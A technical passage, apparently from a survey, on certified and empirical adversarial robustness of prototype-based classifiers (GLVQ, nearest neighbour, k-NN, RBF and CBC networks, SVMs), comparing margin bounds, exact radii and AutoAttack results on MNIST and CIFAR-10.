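The hyperplane formula also works when the attacker's budget is in a norm other than ℓ2. Only the denominator changes. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel by up to ε, it becomes twice the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the two prototypes:

$$\rho_\infty = \frac{d_-^2 - d_+^2}{2\,\|w_+ - w_-\|_1}$$

This avoids the general conversion from the previous section, which divides an ℓ2 margin by 28 on MNIST. The factor of 28 is the worst case, in which the two prototypes differ by the same amount at all 784 pixels. If they differ equally at 100 pixels and agree elsewhere, the right factor is 10, because changes to the other pixels do not help the attacker.

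The table compares results for the 2020 Euclidean GLVQ models. The margin certificates and attacked accuracies come from Saralajew and colleagues, and the exact values from Voráček and Hein.

| Data set and threat model | Certified by margin | Exact robust accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | 34.39% | 67.1% | 67.58% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.85% | 80.9% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 38.10% | 41.5% | 41.60% |
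| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 25.54% | 35.2% | 35.55% |

In every row, the 2020 attack was within 0.7 points of the exact value, while the certificate was between 3 and 78 points too low. Anyone who relied on the certificate instead of the attack would have concluded that almost no MNIST image was safe at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, although four out of five were.

Exact calculation is practical for only some combinations of norms. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to compute the exact radius for nine combinations when pixel values must stay within their valid range. Some of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

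| Classifier's distance | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Exact certification is tractable for Euclidean classifiers against all three attackers because their boundaries are flat. With ℓ1 distance, it can be hard even for two prototypes. Voráček and Hein show this using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. An attacker similarly has to choose which pixels to change within a limit on the total change.

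With ℓ∞ distance, two prototypes are easy to handle, but many right-class prototypes at once are hard. The proof for this case uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each condition involves three true-or-false variables. Each pixel represents a variable, and each right-class prototype represents a condition. Even deciding whether any valid image is closest to a given wrong-class prototype is then as hard as solving the puzzle. The min-max bound is still quick to compute because it uses only one pair of prototypes at a time.

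### Training on the better bound

Since the min-max bound is fast, Voráček and Hein used it to train prototypes as well as to certify them. They adjust the prototypes to maximize the average of

$$\min\{\text{lower bound on } r(x),\; R\}$$

over the training images. The cap R stops training from enlarging the radius of a few very safe images at the expense of many others. For a mislabelled image, they use a negative distance to the boundary, so training still moves the prototypes in a useful direction. Training takes a few hours on a laptop.

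On MNIST, the resulting model has an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% at ε = 1.58, compared with 67.1% for the 2020 GLVQ model. Its ordinary accuracy is also higher, at 97.3% against 95.8%. At ε = 2, its lead in robust accuracy is smaller, at 56.1% against 53.5%.

The mean hypothesis margin ranks these two models in the opposite order. It is 0.39 for the new model and at least 0.54 for GLVQ, since 34.39% of the test images have a GLVQ margin above 1.58 (0.3439 × 1.58 = 0.54). Yet GLVQ is less robust at every perturbation size tested. GLVQ's loss rewards a difference between two distances relative to their sum, whereas the new training directly rewards distance to the boundary, so a prototype that is well placed for one objective may not be well placed for the other.

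Voráček and Hein also compare their model with neural networks trained for certified ℓ2 robustness. At a radius of 1.58, the best deterministic certificate among the networks covers 62.8% of the images, compared with 73.0% for the prototypes. But the same network has an attacked accuracy of 81.9%, so it could be more or less robust than the prototypes.

Randomized smoothing, whose certificates are probabilistic, has a certified accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 1.5, compared with 75.5% for the prototypes. At ε = 2, the same smoothed network has no certified accuracy, but a second one with more noise reaches 44.9%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, the prototypes reach 41.9%, limited by their ordinary accuracy of 49.2%. The best network with a deterministic certificate in the comparison reaches 60.7%, and Saralajew and colleagues give a figure of about 73% for randomized smoothing.

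### How good AutoAttack is when there is a near-exact answer

For the 2020 model with ℓ∞ distance, Voráček and Hein narrowed the gap between attacked and certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 4.19 points to 0.28, or 28 images. AutoAttack lowered the attacked accuracy from 83.61% to 81.04%, and the min-max bound with pixel limits raised the certified accuracy from 79.42% to 80.76%.

The original attack had missed at least 257 vulnerable images, and AutoAttack missed at most 28. Results like this are rare, because for most classifiers nobody has a proof strong enough to show how many adversarial examples AutoAttack overlooks. Voráček and Hein ran the same comparison at three perturbation sizes and on an ℓ∞ model of their own:

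| Model | ε | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ GLVQ, 2020 | 0.1 | 93.52% | 93.52% | 0 |
| | 0.3 | 80.76% | 81.04% | 28 |
| | 0.4 | 61.29% | 62.94% | 165 |
| Voráček and Hein | 0.1 | 91.19% | 91.19% | 0 |
| | 0.3 | 78.68% | 78.86% | 18 |
| | 0.4 | 65.58% | 65.96% | 38 |

At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack found every adversarial example that exists, to the precision reported. At larger ε, it may have missed some, or the certificate may be loose, and finding out would require solving an NP-hard problem. The conditions favoured the attack because the scores it received were plain distances, with no softmax to flatten them. The result is therefore only weak evidence about classifiers with less regular scores, though it is good evidence about nearest prototype classifiers.

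### Why the margin works better in ℓ∞

Voráček and Hein report a mean hypothesis margin of 0.3545 for their ℓ∞ model. The min-max bound is 0.3560 without pixel limits, an increase of 0.4%, and 0.3616 with them. For their ℓ2 model, replacing the margin increased the bound by a factor of nearly five.

The margin is exact in ℓ∞ when moving every pixel towards the wrong-class prototype w₋ also increases the input's distance d₊ from the right-class prototype w₊ by the same amount. This condition fails only when the pixel that determines d₊ gets closer to w₊ as it moves towards w₋.

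For example, take an input at (1, 2), a right-class prototype at (0, 0) and a wrong-class one at (4, −1). The ℓ∞ distances are 2 and 3, so the hypothesis margin is 0.5. The second coordinate determines d₊, but lowering it to approach the wrong-class prototype also moves the input closer to the right-class one. Only the first coordinate lets the attacker approach the wrong-class prototype while moving away from the right-class one. The input differs from them by 3 and 1 in that coordinate, so the true radius is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, twice the margin.

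With two coordinates, losing the largest difference halves the precision of the bound. An image has 784 pixels, so when the largest difference is unusable, another pixel probably has a difference almost as large, and the margin is only slightly too small.

Under Euclidean distance, every pixel difference adds to d₊ and d₋, including the many small ones unrelated to the two classes, so the ratio ‖w₊ − w₋‖/(d₊ + d₋) falls. The means of 0.39 and 1.86 correspond to a ratio of about 0.21, as if d₊ + d₋ were almost five times the distance between the prototypes.

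This also explains why certified training helped less in ℓ∞. The new bound was hardly better than the margin that GLVQ already increased. The new model was less robust than GLVQ at 0.1 and 0.3 and more robust only at 0.4.

### Nearest neighbours as prototypes

The same calculation gives the exact radius for a nearest neighbour classifier, which uses every training point as a prototype. For any MNIST test image, about 54,000 training images have a different label, and each requires its own quadratic program. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method for this case, sort these images by distance and start with the nearest, which usually gives a small adversarial change and rules out nearly all the others. This left an average of 2.53 programs per test image, compared with 25.49 without the sorting.

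Exact radii also make it possible to grade the attacks that researchers had used before. On 100 correctly classified MNIST images, Wang and colleagues found the following mean ℓ2 sizes:

| Method | Mean size |
|---|---|
| Min-max lower bound | 1.370 |
| Exact radius | 1.491 |
| Quadratic programs for the 10 nearest candidates | 1.491 |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed classifier | 1.616 |
| Straight line towards a wrong-class neighbour, best of 10 | 1.755 |
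| Straight line towards a wrong-class mean | 4.561 |

The smallest adversarial change does not always lie on a straight line towards a training point of another class, although an earlier paper had stated that it does. In the running example, moving from (1, 3) straight towards (4, 0) crosses the boundary at (2, 2), after a distance of 1.41, but moving horizontally crosses it after a distance of 1.

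The gradient attack needs a smoothed classifier because a nearest neighbour classifier outputs only a label, which is constant within each region and so provides no gradient to follow. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) replaces the single nearest point with a weighted average of all the training labels, where the weight of a point at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²). An attack on this substitute found changes about 8% larger than necessary.

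Nearest neighbour, which stores the whole training set, is much less robust than classifiers that learn prototypes. On MNIST at ε = 1.58 in ℓ2, its exact robust accuracy is 47.3%, against 67.1% for GLVQ and 73.0% for the model trained by Voráček and Hein, although its ordinary accuracy (96.9%) is higher than GLVQ's. A likely reason is that a single unusual training image creates a region of its own class among images of another, while learned prototypes need not represent such images.

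*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with adversarial pruning, which removes as few training points as possible so that every two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. Each remaining point then has an adversarial radius of at least r, by the hypothesis margin with d₊ = 0. Finding the smallest set to remove is fast with two classes and NP-hard with three or more, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

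Some comparisons with neural networks are more favourable to nearest neighbours. At ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ on MNIST, Wang and colleagues report an error under attack of 27.06% for nearest neighbour and 81.68% for a small convolutional network. But networks trained for certified robustness already had far lower errors at this ε. The convex outer polytope method, for example, had a certified error of 3.67%. Wang and colleagues also ignored the limits on pixel values. Voráček and Hein later certified 78.3% accuracy for nearest neighbour at the same ε, about five points above the 72.94% implied by Wang and colleagues' result. Accounting for the pixel limits probably explains most of the difference.

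Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove the hypothesis margin bound for nearest neighbour and compare the classifier with 69 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Nearest neighbour beat almost all of them against perturbations that they describe as only slightly different from those used in training. In their main example, a network trained for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 is attacked with ℓ2 changes of up to √d × 8/255, where d is the number of pixels. If d counts all 3,072 colour values, this limit is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit RobustBench uses. The test allows every change allowed in training, as well as many that make larger changes to a few pixels. It shows that robustness to one norm may not carry over to another, but it is a much harder threat model than "slightly different" suggests. Nearest neighbour is also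 a poor replacement for the networks because its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 35.7%.

### Votes among several neighbours

A k-nearest neighbour classifier finds the k closest training points and outputs their most common label. With k = 1, each training point has one region of inputs closest to it. With larger k, every set of k training points can have its own region, and the attacker can aim for any region where the most common label is wrong. MNIST's 60,000 training images form about 3.6 × 10¹³ sets of three. Yang and colleagues solve the problem exactly for k = 1 but search only a few nearby regions for larger k.

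Better algorithms can help only so much. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the same calculation as a way to explain a classifier's decisions, since the nearest input with a different label shows what would have to change. With Euclidean distance, the calculation can be done in time nᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾, where n describes the size of the problem. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, and the paper proves that this kind of growth is unavoidable under standard complexity assumptions. With ℓ1 distance, deciding whether an input with a different label exists within a given distance is NP-complete.

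Lower bounds are still quick to compute, and take about the same time for any k. Wang and colleagues adapt the min-max bound by replacing the largest and smallest values with the (k + 1)/2-th largest and smallest, because the attacker has to change a majority of the votes. But the gap between the lower bound and their attack's upper bound widens quickly as k grows. In a test on the digits 0 and 8, the mean lower bound was 2.27 for k = 1 and 2.18 for k = 9, while the mean upper bound rose from 2.49 to 3.79. These figures don't establish whether voting makes the classifier more robust, because the true radius at k = 9 could be smaller or much larger than at k = 1.

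*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) uses a simpler certificate, for a learned distance that changes by at most κ for each unit of change in the input. If the gap between the distances to the k-th and (k + 1)-th neighbours is more than 2κ‖δ‖, the perturbation δ cannot change the set of k neighbours or their vote. This certificate is safe but pessimistic, because those two distances are often almost equal when there are thousands of training points, and swapping one neighbour for another with the same label does not change the vote.

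In 2021, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed GeoAdEx, a geometric search that needs no gradients, in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*.

1. Find the region that contains the input, in which all points have the same k nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the distance from the input to each wall of this region and put the walls in a queue, nearest first.
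3. Cross the nearest wall into the next region and add that region's walls to the queue.
4. Stop when the nearest wall in the queue leads to a region with the wrong label. The distance to that wall is the exact adversarial radius.

If the search stops early, the distance to the last wall taken from the queue is a lower bound on the radius, because the search has already examined everything closer. The smallest adversarial change found so far is an upper bound. To handle larger data sets, Sitawarin and colleagues consider only some of the possible walls, so this version can miss a nearby region. It still finds valid adversarial examples, but it no longer guarantees the exact radius or a lower bound.

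Across seven data sets, the approximate version of GeoAdEx found smaller changes on average than the best existing attack for each data set: 11% smaller for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. The strongest competitor was usually the gradient attack from *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), which replaces the vote with a smooth function. For k = 7, that attack's mean change was slightly smaller than GeoAdEx's on three data sets. These differences probably reflect random variation between runs, because GeoAdEx uses that attack's result as its starting upper bound and so should not end with a larger value on the same data. GeoAdEx sometimes took about ten times as long as the second-best attack.

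*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a theoretical reason to use a large k. It finds that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, robustness falls to zero wherever both labels can occur for the same input, because every neighbourhood eventually contains points with the wrong label. The paper finds different behaviour when k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of input values and n the number of training points. For MNIST this expression is about 23,000, nearly four times the number of training images in each class. Hagai and Weiss argue that the problem does not arise for image benchmarks, where ε is small enough that a change within it should not alter the true label. If the classes are separated in this way, a single neighbour is enough in the limit of infinite data.

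## RBF networks: 68% under attack, 0.2% certified

The exact certificates for Euclidean prototypes depend on flat decision boundaries. In an RBF network, every centre contributes to every score, so the boundary between two classes lies where two sums of exponentials are equal. This boundary is usually curved, so a quadratic program no longer gives the exact distance to it. The classifier with 68.1% attacked accuracy and 0.2% certified accuracy is a special kind of RBF network called classification by components (CBC). More than half of the gap between the two accuracies seems to come from one step in the proof, which handles squared distances.

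### Evidence for and against a class

A CBC network stores K components, each the size of an image. Write $h_k(x) = \exp(-d(x, w_k)/\sigma_k)$ for the response of component k to an input x, as in any RBF network. CBC treats this response as the probability that the component is present in the image. For each class c it learns two non-negative weights per component. Through $p_{c,k}$ the component's presence counts in favour of the class, and through $n_{c,k}$ its absence does. The score is

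$$s_c(x) = \sum_k \Big( p_{c,k}\, h_k(x) + n_{c,k}\,\big(1 - h_k(x)\big) \Big), \qquad \sum_k \left(p_{c,k} + n_{c,k}\right) = 1$$

Saralajew and colleagues use the term "negative reasoning" for using the absence of a feature as evidence. They also trained a variant that compares small patches of the image, and it recognized an American-style 7 partly by the absence of circles, which would have suggested a 9.

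Collecting the terms in $h_k$ turns this into an ordinary RBF network in which component k has weight $p_{c,k} - n_{c,k}$ and the constant is the sum of the $n_{c,k}$. The only difference is that each class's weights must form a probability distribution. This constraint puts all the weights on a common scale, so a person can read them as shares of the evidence.

The constraint lowers accuracy. On MNIST, with 20 centres each, an ordinary RBF network reaches 92.2% and CBC 87.4%. A version of CBC without negative reasoning reaches 77.3%, and Saralajew and colleagues attribute the ten-point difference to negative reasoning. But they trained those two models with different losses. When they used the same loss for both kinds of network, the accuracies were 87.8% and 85.8%, so the choice of loss probably explains most of the difference.

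An earlier CBC, from 2019, gave all components equal weight and let a class ignore some of them. It tended to learn the same component several times. One network had several identical components for the digit 0 and none specific to 4, 5, 8 or 9, and it told those four digits apart little better than chance.

### From the triangle inequality to a quadratic

The certificate starts from the same fact as the hypothesis margin: changing the input by δ changes its distance to any component by at most ‖δ‖. Suppose for now that all components share one temperature σ. Each response then changes by a limited factor:

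$$h_k(x)\, e^{-\|\delta\|/\sigma} \;\le\; h_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_k(x)\, e^{\|\delta\|/\sigma}$$

Take a correctly classified input with label y and one wrong class c. Some responses help y stay ahead, namely those that count for y by their presence or for c by their absence. The others help c. In the worst case every helpful response shrinks by the full factor and every harmful one grows by it. Write

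$$H = \sum_k (p_{y,k} + n_{c,k})\,h_k(x), \qquad G = \sum_k (n_{y,k} + p_{c,k})\,h_k(x), \qquad B = \sum_k n_{y,k} - \sum_k n_{c,k}$$

and let $u = e^{\|\delta\|/\sigma}$. The lead of class y over class c after the attack is then at least

$$s_y(x+\delta) - s_c(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{H}{u} - G\,u + B$$

At u = 1 the right-hand side is the lead without an attack, which is positive. It falls steadily as u grows, so it reaches zero exactly once. Multiplying by u gives the quadratic $G u^2 - B u - H = 0$, whose positive root is

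$$u_c = \frac{B + \sqrt{B^2 + 4GH}}{2G}$$

No change smaller than σ ln u_c can put class c ahead. The attacker may choose any wrong class, so Theorem 1 takes the smallest value:

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \sigma \min_{c \neq y} \ln u_c$$

Without negative reasoning, B is zero and the bound becomes (σ/2) ln(s_y/s_c) for the closest competitor. If each class also has just one component, the logarithm is (d₋ − d₊)/σ, so the temperature cancels and the bound equals the hypothesis margin, (d₋ − d₊)/2. In the running example, with components at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the input at (1, 3), Theorem 1 therefore gives 0.54 at any temperature, while the true radius is 1.0.

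When the components have separate temperatures, the theorem uses the smallest one for all of them, because the component with the smallest temperature reacts most strongly to a given change. This can make the bound much smaller than it needs to be. If we add a third component that neither class uses to the running example, with a temperature one tenth of the others', the bound drops from 0.54 to 0.054, even though the classifier behaves exactly as before. Saralajew and colleagues report that, with separate temperatures, some became so small during training that their components learned nothing. Such a component can determine the certified radius of every image even though it contributes almost nothing to any score.

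The bound also becomes looser when two classes share a component. Theorem 1 allows the same response to shrink where it supports the right class and grow where it supports the wrong one, although it cannot do both at once. Suppose each class in the running example gives weight 0.8 to its own component and 0.2 to the other. The boundary doesn't move, but at a temperature of 1 the bound falls from 0.54 to 0.31. Subtracting one class's weights from the other's before applying the worst case would bring the bound back to 0.54.

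The same subtraction could fill the blank entries for ordinary RBF networks in the results. Saralajew and colleagues state that they cannot calculate certified accuracy for these networks. Their theorem takes CBC's probabilities as input, and the proof relies on those weights being non-negative to decide which responses to shrink and which to grow. Weights in an ordinary network can have either sign, but they are known after training. One can therefore subtract class c's weight from class y's for each centre, then shrink the response where the difference is positive and grow it where the difference is negative. This leads to a quadratic of the same form.

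### What squaring does to the proof

The CBC with the 0.2% certificate uses squared distances, which have no fixed limit on how fast they change as the input moves. If an input at distance d from a component moves straight away from it by ‖δ‖, the squared distance grows by 2d‖δ‖ + ‖δ‖². Moving by 1 therefore adds 3 to the squared distance when d = 1 and 41 when d = 20.

Theorem 2 deals with this by treating every component as if it were the farthest one. Let β, without a subscript, be the largest distance from the input to any component. Then no squared distance can change by more than

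$$3\|\delta\|^2 + 2\beta\|\delta\|$$

The rest of the proof goes through with this expression in place of ‖δ‖. The certified radius b is the positive solution of

$$3b^2 + 2\beta b = \sigma_{\min} \min_{c\neq y} \ln u_c \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad b = \frac{-\beta + \sqrt{\beta^2 + 3\,\sigma_{\min} \min_c \ln u_c}}{3}$$

In the running example with one component per class and a shared temperature, the squared distances are 10 and 18, so σ ln u is (18 − 10)/2 = 4. The farther component is at distance β = √18 = 4.24, and the certified radius is (−4.24 + √30)/3 = 0.41. Adding a component at distance 20 that neither class uses leaves the right-hand side at 4 but raises β to 20, which reduces the certified radius to (−20 + √412)/3 = 0.10. The true radius is 1.0 in both cases.

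The coefficient 3 comes from applying the triangle inequality twice, and a more direct argument replaces it with 1. That would raise the first bound only from 0.41 to 0.45 and would barely affect the second. The bounds are weak mainly because of β. A network that recognizes ten digits needs components for all of them, so every image is far from some component.

A small temperature makes matters worse. Without negative reasoning, certifying an image at radius ε requires the right class's score to exceed every other score by a factor of

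$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,(3\varepsilon^2 + 2\beta\varepsilon)}{\sigma_{\min}}\right)$$

Saralajew and colleagues started all temperatures at 58. At that temperature, if the farthest component is at distance 10, the factor for ε = 1 is 2.2, which a confident classifier can reach. If one temperature drops to 10 during training, the factor rises to about 100.

Keeping each component's own distance and temperature in the worst case avoids both problems, but gives no closed formula for the radius. The attacked lead is then bounded by a sum of K different exponentials, and we have to search for the radius at which that sum reaches zero. In the running example this gives 0.54 even with squared distances, and the unused component at distance 20 does not affect the result. The formula in Theorem 2 is more convenient for training, which requires evaluating the bound and its gradient many times for every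 image.

### Four versions of one network

The MNIST experiment compares small models. Each CBC or RBF network has 20 components, and each GLVQ model has 20 prototypes, two per class. Each CBC class has two sets of weights, intended for two ways of writing the digit, and takes the higher result as its score. The standard CBC training uses a margin loss, which aims for the correct class's probability to lead by 0.3. Saralajew and colleagues trained each model five times, for 40 rounds each, without altering the training images, then ran AutoAttack with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, 1 and 1.58.

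The main results include only the version with squared distances and separate temperatures. The appendix has all four combinations, and the next table gives the mean percentages at ε = 1.

| Distance in the exponent | Temperatures | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | shared | 82.6 | 61.5 | 36.0 | 25.5 |
| plain | separate | 77.6 | 54.6 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
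| squared | shared | 86.6 | 66.6 | 5.5 | 61.1 |
| squared | separate | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 | 67.9 |

With unsquared distances and a shared temperature, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 25.5 points. GLVQ has a gap of about the same size in this experiment, so a gap this large seems to be normal when using the triangle inequality with Euclidean distance. Squaring the distances widens the gap by 36 points if the temperature is shared and by 37 if it isn't. Using separate temperatures widens it by only 5 to 7 points.

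The four rows are separately trained networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proof. The version with plain distances and separate temperatures is a worse classifier, and Saralajew and colleagues found that some of its components had diverged during training. But the two versions with squared distances nearly match each other in accuracy, both on clean inputs and under attack, so the difference in their certified accuracy must come mostly from the proof.

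Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy rank the four versions in almost opposite orders, and the network with the lowest certified accuracy withstands AutoAttack best. Someone choosing by certified accuracy would pick the first version, which has 4.8 points less ordinary accuracy than the last and loses 6.6 more images per hundred under attack.

### The effect of the threshold

The RBF network's certified accuracy rises from 0.2% to 32.3% when the perturbation size is halved. The table lists attacked accuracy first, then certified accuracy.

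| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBC, plain, shared | 73.1 / 59.8 | 61.5 / 36.0 | 46.9 / 17.4 |
| CBC, squared, shared | 78.0 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 5.5 | 50.9 / 0.0 |
| CBC, squared, separate | 79.1 / 32.3 | 68.1 / 0.2 | 52.2 / 0.0 |
| GLVQ | 71.2 / 57.0 | 59.6 / 32.3 | 44.6 / 14.0 |

About 3,200 of the 10,000 test images therefore have a certified radius between 0.5 and 1, and about 20 have a larger one. If the proof gave every image a certified radius twice as large, the certified figure at ε = 1 would rise from 0.2% to 32.3%, the same as the figure for GLVQ. A proof that is loose by a constant factor can therefore give a respectable figure at one ε and a near-zero figure at another, even though accuracy under attack changes by only 11 points between them.

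How much of the gap each cause accounts for also depends on the threshold. At ε = 1, separate temperatures account for only a small share, partly because the squared network with a shared temperature has just 5.5% certified accuracy left to lose. At ε = 0.5, separate temperatures lower certified accuracy by 17 points, from 49.4% to 32.3%, in networks that do about equally well under attack. Squaring lowers it by 10 points at this threshold if the temperature is shared.

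At the customary MNIST perturbation size of 1.58, both squared versions have zero certified accuracy, but each still classifies about half the images correctly under attack.

### Training on the bound

The logarithm in Theorem 1 is negative for a mislabelled image, so training on the theorem's expression can encourage both correct labels and large certified radii. Saralajew and colleagues used the expression as a training loss, capped at a radius of 1.58, and called the result Robust CBC. With squared distances, the formula may have no real solution for a mislabelled image, so they instead used σ_min ln u multiplied by a constant.

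For the version with squared distances and separate temperatures, this raised certified accuracy at ε = 1 from 0.2% to 15.2% and lowered attacked accuracy from 68.1% to 62.8%. The new network is easier to certify but probably less robust. Saralajew and colleagues give the plausible reason that the extra inequality behind Theorem 2 makes the loss a poor stand-in for the true radius. Training then lowers β and raises the smallest temperature, but neither change necessarily moves the boundary away from any image.

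With plain distances and separate temperatures, training on the bound raised accuracy under attack from 54.6% to 61.3% and certified accuracy from 23.8% to 35.0%. The standard CBC with one shared temperature already reaches 61.5% and 36.0%, so training on the bound achieved no more than sharing the temperature does.

The result is also sensitive to the factor for mislabelled images. With squared distances and a shared temperature, a factor of 0.09 gave an ordinary accuracy of 87.2%, an attacked accuracy of 60.6% and a certified accuracy of 16.3%. A factor of 1 raised ordinary accuracy to 92.5% but lowered attacked accuracy to 54.2% and certified accuracy to 0.5%, because training then focused on correcting mistakes.

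GLVQ has the highest certified accuracy of the Euclidean-distance models in the main comparison, at 32.3%, and its accuracy under attack is 59.6%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that Robust CBC is more accurate and withstands attack better but has lower certified robustness. Their appendix weakens the claim about certified robustness, because the CBC with plain distances and a shared temperature slightly beats GLVQ on all three measures. GLVQ's 32.3% also comes from the hypothesis margin. The quadratic programs of Voráček and Hein could have quickly computed its exact robust accuracy for 20 prototypes, but the paper doesn't report it. In the 2020 Euclidean GLVQ models, the exact value was always within a percentage point of the accuracy under attack. If the same is true here, GLVQ's exact robust accuracy is close to 59%, and the differences in certified accuracy mainly reflect the quality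 of the three proofs.

### How far to trust the 68.1%

The 68% figure depends on AutoAttack having received usable scores. Saralajew and colleagues specify AutoAttack's standard settings but not which scores they passed to it. The obvious choice is the class probabilities $s_c$. CBC has no softmax that could round these to 0 and 1. Its scores are weighted averages of the responses, so they are not at risk of rounding to 0 or 1 unless the responses are.

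At the starting temperature of 58, a component at squared distance 100 has a response of 0.18 and a usable gradient. In single precision, a response rounds to zero only when the squared distance is more than about 100 times the temperature. If the component's temperature fell to 0.5, its response would round to zero and an attack would get no gradient from it. But a change of size 1 could reduce the squared distance only to 81, where the response would still be zero, so the missing gradient would not weaken the attack. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, provides a further check. The attacked accuracy is therefore probably not far above the true value, though nobody has computed that value exactly for a network of this kind.

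Saralajew and colleagues defend their figures by citing Voráček and Hein, but the near-exact results in that paper are only weak evidence about sums of exponentials. They also say their models' true robustness might be significantly higher, which must mean higher than the certified figures.

They leave open why networks without any robust training do so well under attack. They found networks with good certificates whose weights were spread over several components, which counts against the idea that CBC's weights become all-or-nothing during training and turn it into a GLVQ-like classifier with a large hypothesis margin. They also tested whether a larger lead in probability means a larger adversarial radius. They trained 1,000 models that all solved a simple artificial problem perfectly, then ranked them by average lead and by average certified bound, and the two rankings did not agree.

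The ordinary RBF network's accuracy falls from 92.2% without an attack to 61.9% under attack at ε = 1 and 29.9% at ε = 1.58, where CBC still has 52.2%. Of these Euclidean models, it is the most accurate without an attack and the least accurate at the largest perturbation size. CBC's constraint on the weights may help, because an unconstrained network can separate similar digits using small differences between large terms, and a small change to the image can reverse such a difference. This is a guess, since the two networks also had different training losses.

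### Certificates from slopes

Another way to certify a smooth classifier is to limit how steep its scores are. If class y leads class c by some amount, and the lead can shrink by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then the attacker needs a change of at least the lead divided by L. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) states this in a general form:

$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min_{c \neq y} \frac{s_y(x) - s_c(x)}{L_c}$$

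Here $L_c$ is a Lipschitz constant of the lead, the most the lead can change per unit of distance the input moves. A global constant has to hold everywhere, while a local one has to hold only in a region around the input, but then the certified radius can't extend beyond that region.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived the first formal guarantees that give each input its own lower bound. They also introduced a penalty on these slopes, called Cross-Lipschitz regularization, and applied it to neural networks and kernel methods. Training with the penalty improved robustness with little or no loss of accuracy. A kernel method scores an input by its weighted similarity to stored points. With the Gaussian kernel, it has the same form as an RBF network with squared distances, so such slope bounds were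 available for these classifiers seven years before Theorem 2.

In the running example, the local bound is nearly twice the global one. Each class has one Gaussian component with weight 1 and temperature 10. At the input (1, 3), the class scores are 0.368 and 0.165, a lead of 0.203. The lead changes fastest at (2, 0), midway between the components, at 0.54 per unit of distance, so the global bound is 0.203/0.54 = 0.38. Within 0.7 of the input, the lead changes by at most 0.29 per unit, so the local bound is 0.203/0.29 = 0.70.

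One can do better still by looking at the ratio of the scores instead of their difference. With squared Euclidean distances, a shared temperature and no negative reasoning, every response contains the same factor exp(−‖x‖²/σ), which cancels in the ratio. The slope of ln(s_y/s_c) is then at most 2D/σ, where D is the largest distance between a component used by class y and one used by class c. Hence

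$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min_{c\neq y} \frac{\sigma \ln\!\big(s_y(x)/s_c(x)\big)}{2D}$$

In the running example, this formula gives 8/(2 × 4) = 1.0, which is the true radius. With one component per class, it is the same as Voráček and Hein's hyperplane formula.

| Certificate for the running example, Gaussian responses, σ = 10 | Radius |
|---|---|
| Global slope of the lead | 0.38 |
| Theorem 2 | 0.41 |
| Separate worst case for each component | 0.54 |
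| Local slope of the lead | 0.70 |
| Slope of the logarithm of the ratio | 1.00 |
| True radius | 1.00 |

The last of these certificates is never weaker than Theorem 2 where both apply. Each component lies within β of the input, so any two are at most 2β apart, and even D = 2β gives a radius at least as large as Theorem 2's. A natural test would be the network with squared distances, a shared temperature and no negative reasoning. At ε = 1 its attacked accuracy is 53.9%, and Theorem 2 certifies 8.7%. The ratio argument fails for the full CBC because negative reasoning adds constants to the scores, so the common factor no longer cancels. The difficulty of certifying squared distances therefore comes from using the triangle inequality, which does not account for how the squared terms largely cancel when two classes are compared.

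### Support vector machines and Gaussian processes

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also has the form of an RBF network, with some of the training points, called support vectors, as its centres. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), Ranzato and Zanella developed a certificate for support vector machines with Gaussian, linear or polynomial kernels and implemented it in a tool called SAVer. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified no other verification method for support vector machines.

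SAVer uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. It runs the classifier on a description of the whole set of allowed inputs instead of on a single input. Each step of the calculation produces a description that always includes every possible result but may also include impossible ones. If the final description allows only the original input's label, the classifier is robust at that input.

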